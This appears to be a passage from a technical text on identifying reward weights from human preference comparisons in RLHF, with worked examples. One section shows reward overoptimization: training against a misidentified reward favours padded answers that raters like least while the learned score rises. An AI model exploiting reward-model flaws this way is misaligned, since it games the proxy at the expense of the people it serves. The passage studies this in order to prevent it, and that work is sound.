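Aguirregabiria and Suzuki report that most papers in their field describe setting a cost to zero as a normalization, not an assumption. This is fair if the observer wants to predict behaviour in the same environment, or after a change that adds known amounts to the rewards. Removing an option is also safe if the states and the transitions under the remaining options stay the same. For changes to the rewards alone, Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that only three kinds of linear change are safe whatever the transition probabilities are: adding known amounts, multiplying all rewards by one number, and adding the same constant to all of them. Any other linear change has to be checked against the transition probabilities.

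Setting a cost to zero is a substantive assumption if the prediction involves a percentage change in an unidentified cost, or new transition probabilities for something that this cost depends on. It is also substantive whenever someone reads the estimates as actual costs. Someone who read an estimated entry cost of −0.5 this way would conclude that firms receive money for entering, when they actually pay 9.

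Outside data can sometimes test the assumption. Kalouptsidi and colleagues studied American farmers' yearly choice of whether to plant crops. An earlier model had set the costs of switching to other uses, such as pasture, to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead estimated these costs, using land prices as a measure of what a field is worth to its owner, and rejected the hypothesis that they are all zero. The two versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, which resembles a tax on fertilizer.

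If no such data exist, the observer can replace the convention with a weaker assumption and report a range. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues study how much can be learned this way in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In the example with new and old engines, suppose the observer assumes only that replacing an old engine costs at least as much as replacing a new one, because old engines have less resale value. This assumption rules out the second set of rewards. It doesn't determine the running costs, but it implies that with faulty parts the company would replace at most 19% of its old engines each month, down from 50%.

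## Comparing language model answers: weights from preferences

Rust had to infer what each choice was worth to Zurcher from decisions whose effects lasted for years. Developers of language models can more simply show a person two answers to the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. They use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

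A linear reward model scores answer y to prompt x as w·φ(x,y). The features can be named qualities, such as length, or the numbers a language model computes just before its last layer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the count of these numbers as 4,096 for Mistral 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. Developers usually keep training these internal features along with the weights, but here the features are fixed, so only the weights are unknown.

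### Only differences count

The standard model of the comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·[φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)]))

A person who follows this formula is a soft-optimal expert with two actions, no later decisions and λ = 1. The log odds of the preference equal w times the difference in features, so we can fit the weights by logistic regression on feature differences.

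A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both answers, so it cancels when their rewards are compared, as does a constant. For example, neither answer can change whether the prompt asks for medical advice, just as the commuter's choice can't change the rain. A feature that combines prompt and answer, such as caution in answers to medical prompts, does not cancel.

These cancellations do no harm when the developer trains the language model. Training usually maximizes the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from a reference model π₀. The best policy is then

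π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Adding any function of the prompt to r multiplies the weight of every answer to that prompt by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The missing prompt weights matter when comparing scores across prompts, for example to find the questions a model answers worst.

The scale of the weights depends on how consistent the raters are, as it does for any soft-optimal expert. If more careful raters with the same tastes preferred an answer 88% of the time instead of 73%, the log odds would double from 1 to 2, and so would all the weights. In the formula for π, doubling the weights has the same effect as halving β, so a developer who tunes β by trial and error can correct for the change in scale. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues avoid assuming any particular level of consistency by treating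 each comparison as a linear inequality, as for an optimal expert.

### Three features and three comparisons

Suppose there are three features: length in hundreds of words, detail (measured by the number of concrete examples), and whether the answer contains a bulleted list. In the training answers, every extra hundred words comes with one extra example. Many raters compare the two answers in each of three pairs.

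| Pair | Length difference | Detail difference | List difference | Prefer first answer | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | w₁ + w₂ = 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 73% | w₃ = 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 73% | 2w₁ + 2w₂ − w₃ = 1 |

The third equation follows from the other two, so the unidentified direction is (1, −1, 0). For example, the weights (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (−0.5, 1.5, 1) all fit perfectly. The first set means that people like long answers, the second that they like detail and ignore length, and the third that they dislike length but accept it for the sake of detail.

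*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) makes the weights identifiable by requiring them to sum to zero. This is harmless if each answer has its own feature and the comparisons link all the answers, directly or through others, because adding a constant to every weight then raises every score equally. In the example, however, the comparisons fix the sum of the weights at 2, so the requirement would contradict the data. The requirement also depends on units, because measuring length in single words would divide w₁ by 100.

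More useful for other features is the way Zhu and Jordan's team measures error. Let Σ be the average of (φ − φ′)(φ − φ′)ᵀ over the compared pairs. If Δ is the error in the weights, its size is

‖Δ‖_Σ = √(ΔᵀΣΔ)

Like the Hessian norm in the section on human movement, this norm doesn't measure errors that leave predictions unchanged, such as moving weight from length to detail. Zhu and colleagues prove that if rewards are bounded, the best-fitting weights from n comparisons with d features have an error in this norm of at most order √((d + log(1/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound therefore doesn't constrain how weight is split between length and detail.

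### Weights from real preferences

Whether two qualities vary separately depends on where the answers come from. Movva, Milli and colleagues (*What's in My Human Feedback?*, 2026) call a preference for a quality measurable if the two answers in some pairs differ in that quality, and expressed if the quality also predicts which answer people choose. They compared two datasets whose raters had the same instructions. In PRISM, which samples answers from 21 models, answers differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to respond. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, which differ more in content.

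For each of seven datasets, Movva and colleagues trained a network to describe the difference between two answers using about four active features out of 32, and had a language model name the features. They then fitted a logistic regression for each feature, controlling for the difference in word count. On LMArena, formatting with headings and lists raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. All the features together gave an average AUC of 0.672, where AUC measures how well a model ranks outcomes and chance is 0.5. A reward model not limited to these features reached 0.766.

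Without the control for length, features that resemble length appear as preferences. But the regression holds only length fixed, so the effect of formatting may include the effect of clarity or anything else that usually accompanies it. Movva and colleagues state that they cannot be sure the features cause the choices. Putting every feature into one regression does not solve the problem, because weight can then move to highly correlated features, as *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) points out in a study of language models' own preferences. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) refits its length-controlled effects on resampled data. Resampling reveals noise, but if length and detail always rise together in the original data, they also rise together in every resample.

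*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) fitted separate weights to each person's choices. About 450 people each made 20 choices between actions in moral dilemmas, and another 449 each made 20 choices between films. The text of each option had 4,096 features. Twenty choices can determine at most 20 independent combinations of a person's weights, so at least 4,076 remain undetermined.

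To reduce the number of unknowns, Wojtowicz and colleagues asked a language model for reasons to choose each option. They condensed the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour for films, and found the direction in the 4,096 features that best matched each dimension. They then fitted ten weights per person with a penalty on squared weights. Among the people who gave only choices, these weights predicted held-out choices better than weights on ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

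Better predictions don't show that the individual weights are stable, and two other results suggest caution. The first concerns independence, the share of a dimension's variation that the other dimensions cannot predict. It averaged between 0.84 and 0.90 for dilemmas, films and wines, but only 0.54 for language model answers, whose 15 dimensions include conciseness, structure, clarity and depth. At 0.54, a weight's standard error is about 36% larger than it would be if the dimensions were independent. Some pairs of dimensions may also overlap much more than the average. Wojtowicz and colleagues did not fit weights to people's choices between such answers, so the effect on real weights remains untested.

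The second result comes from people who could reject individual inferences about their taste in films. Their corrections changed the weights, but prediction accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, which was not significant. People still clearly preferred the profiles based on the corrected weights. Neither the similar accuracy nor the preference shows which weights are closer to the truth.

### When the model optimizes the reward

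A reward model ranks the training answers correctly however it splits the weight between length and detail, but training a language model against it favours the highest-scoring answers, including ones that raters never saw. Suppose the raters' true weights in the three-feature example are (−0.5, 1.5, 1). A small penalty on squared weights would choose the even split, (0.5, 0.5, 1). The table gives the scores of three answers without lists.

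| Answer | Length | Detail | Length only | Even split | Detail only | Raters' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Padded | 6 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| Dense | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All four sets of weights give the ordinary answer the same score, and they would do the same for any other answer in which length and detail rise together. With the even split, the padded answer scores highest, although raters would like it least.

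Suppose the reference model writes the ordinary answer 99.8% of the time and each of the others 0.1% of the time. In 175 random pairs, an unusual answer would appear less than once on average. Training with the even split then gives the following results.

| Penalty β | Share of padded answers | Average learned reward | Average reward under raters' weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
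| 1 | 0.3% | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 2.13 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 2.96 | −2.78 |

As β decreases, the learned reward rises while the raters' reward drops sharply. In Lazzati and Metelli's terms, the same feedback is informative enough for one application, ranking ordinary answers, but not for another, choosing the best answer.

Zhu and colleagues cite experiments by Gao and colleagues (2022) in which the true reward first rose during training and then fell. A linear reward can produce this pattern if the model first adopts features whose weights the data determine well, such as lists, and only later separates length from detail.

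### Why a pessimistic estimate helps

Zhu and colleagues prove that choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward can fail no matter how much data the developer collects. In their example, four answers have features (1,1), (1,0), (0,0) and (0,1), and the true weights are −1 and 0.1, so the fourth answer is best. (A third feature is zero for every answer, so its weight doesn't affect the rewards and only makes the weights sum to zero.) Raters compare the first two answers many times, but the second and third only once.

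Only that single comparison provides information about the first weight. The second answer is worse but wins 27% of the time, and the fitted first weight is then positive. The developer therefore picks the first or second answer and loses at least 1 compared with the best. Further comparisons of the first two answers don't correct the mistake, because both have the same value of the first feature. The error in the Σ norm still shrinks, because the one comparison that is informative about the first weight makes up a shrinking share of the data.

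The pessimistic estimate subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the fitted reward. Up to a factor that shrinks as data accumulate, the penalty for an answer with features φ is

√( (φ − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ − v) )

Here λ is a small positive number and v is a reference vector. The score is the lowest reward relative to v across all weights in a confidence region around the estimate. This resembles the worst-case planning in Lavaland. In the example, the penalty stays large for the first two answers but shrinks for the fourth, so with enough data the developer picks the fourth.

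The reference vector serves the same purpose as the reference point in Lavaland. Without it, a feature that equals 1 in every answer would make the penalty grow without limit as λ approaches zero. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

The ordinary answer is the natural reference for the padded and dense answers. Let t = w₁ − w₂, which the comparisons do not determine. Since w₁ + w₂ = 1, the padded answer's reward minus the ordinary answer's is 1 + 3t, and the dense answer's reward minus the ordinary answer's is −t. If t can be anywhere between −2 and 2, the lowest possible differences are −5 for the padded answer and −2 for the dense one, so a pessimistic developer keeps the ordinary answer. The developer avoids the padded answer but also misses the dense one, which raters would like most.

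Liu and colleagues explain that the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model also discourages training from exploiting flaws in the reward model, and Zhu and colleagues see their result as a theoretical reason for using this penalty. However, the penalty depends on how rare an answer is, not on how uncertain its reward is. A rare answer receives the same penalty whether it differs from ordinary answers in a well-determined feature or in an undetermined one.

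### Choosing which pairs to compare

In the example, comparing an answer with one that is one unit longer and one unit less detailed would determine how the sum w₁ + w₂ = 1 is split between the two weights. With the raters' true weights, the log odds of preferring the longer answer are −0.5 − 1.5 = −2, so about 12% would prefer it. Combining w₁ − w₂ = −2 with w₁ + w₂ = 1 gives w₁ = −0.5 and w₂ = 1.5.

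Some pairs tell a developer more than others. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies a standard formula in which each comparison contributes

p(1 − p)(φ − φ′)(φ − φ′)ᵀ

to the information about the weights, where p is the probability that the first answer wins. For the same difference in features, a pair that splits raters evenly is about five times as informative as one that 95% of them decide the same way. To separate length from detail, a good pair would therefore be a long, vague answer and a short, detailed one that people like about equally.

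The developer should also consider which weights the trained model will rely on. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. With n labelled pairs, they prove upper and lower bounds on the loss of the final model that are both proportional to

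tr(FΣ†) / n

where Σ† is the pseudo-inverse of Σ. For a linear model, F is the covariance of the features of its answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, when the model is fully optimized. An error in the weights therefore counts for more in directions in which the optimized model's answers vary.

Suppose there are only two kinds of pairs, one in which the longer answer is more detailed and one in which it is less detailed. If every feature difference has norm 1 and a share q of the labels goes to the first kind, the trace is F₁/q + F₂/(1 − q), where F₁ and F₂ are the variances of the model's answers in the two directions.

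| Variances F₁ and F₂ | Trace with 95% of labels on the first kind | Best share for the first kind | Trace at the best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 29.5 | 75% | 16 |
| 1 and 1 | 21.1 | 50% | 4 |

When the optimized model varies length and detail separately as much as together, neglecting the second kind of pair increases the loss about fivefold.

The developer doesn't know the optimized model before collecting labels, so Han and colleagues compute the design from the reference model. They tested this on GPT-2-large with film reviews, choosing 175 comparisons either from 1,000 prompts or from eight answers to each of 175 prompts. In both cases, the chosen comparisons gave a better trade-off between positive sentiment and distance from the reference model than an arbitrary selection did. With Pythia-2.8B, they selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.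 As the judge, GPT-4.1 favoured the resulting answers more often than those from an arbitrary selection of the same size. Han and colleagues measured the quality of the final models in these experiments but did not measure the accuracy of individual weights.

In simulations, choosing pairs of answers that the reference model was likely to write performed poorly, presumably because such answers rarely differ in the directions that still need testing. The method also can only use differences that exist among the candidate answers. The theory assumes that the weights vary only in directions along which some candidate pair differs, so its guarantee doesn't cover errors that arise because every long answer in the pool is also detailed. For a design based on the reference model, the guarantee also weakens as the optimized model moves further from the reference model. If training starts to produce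 padded answers, the developer can have raters compare them with ordinary ones, which would help determine how the weight is split between length and detail.
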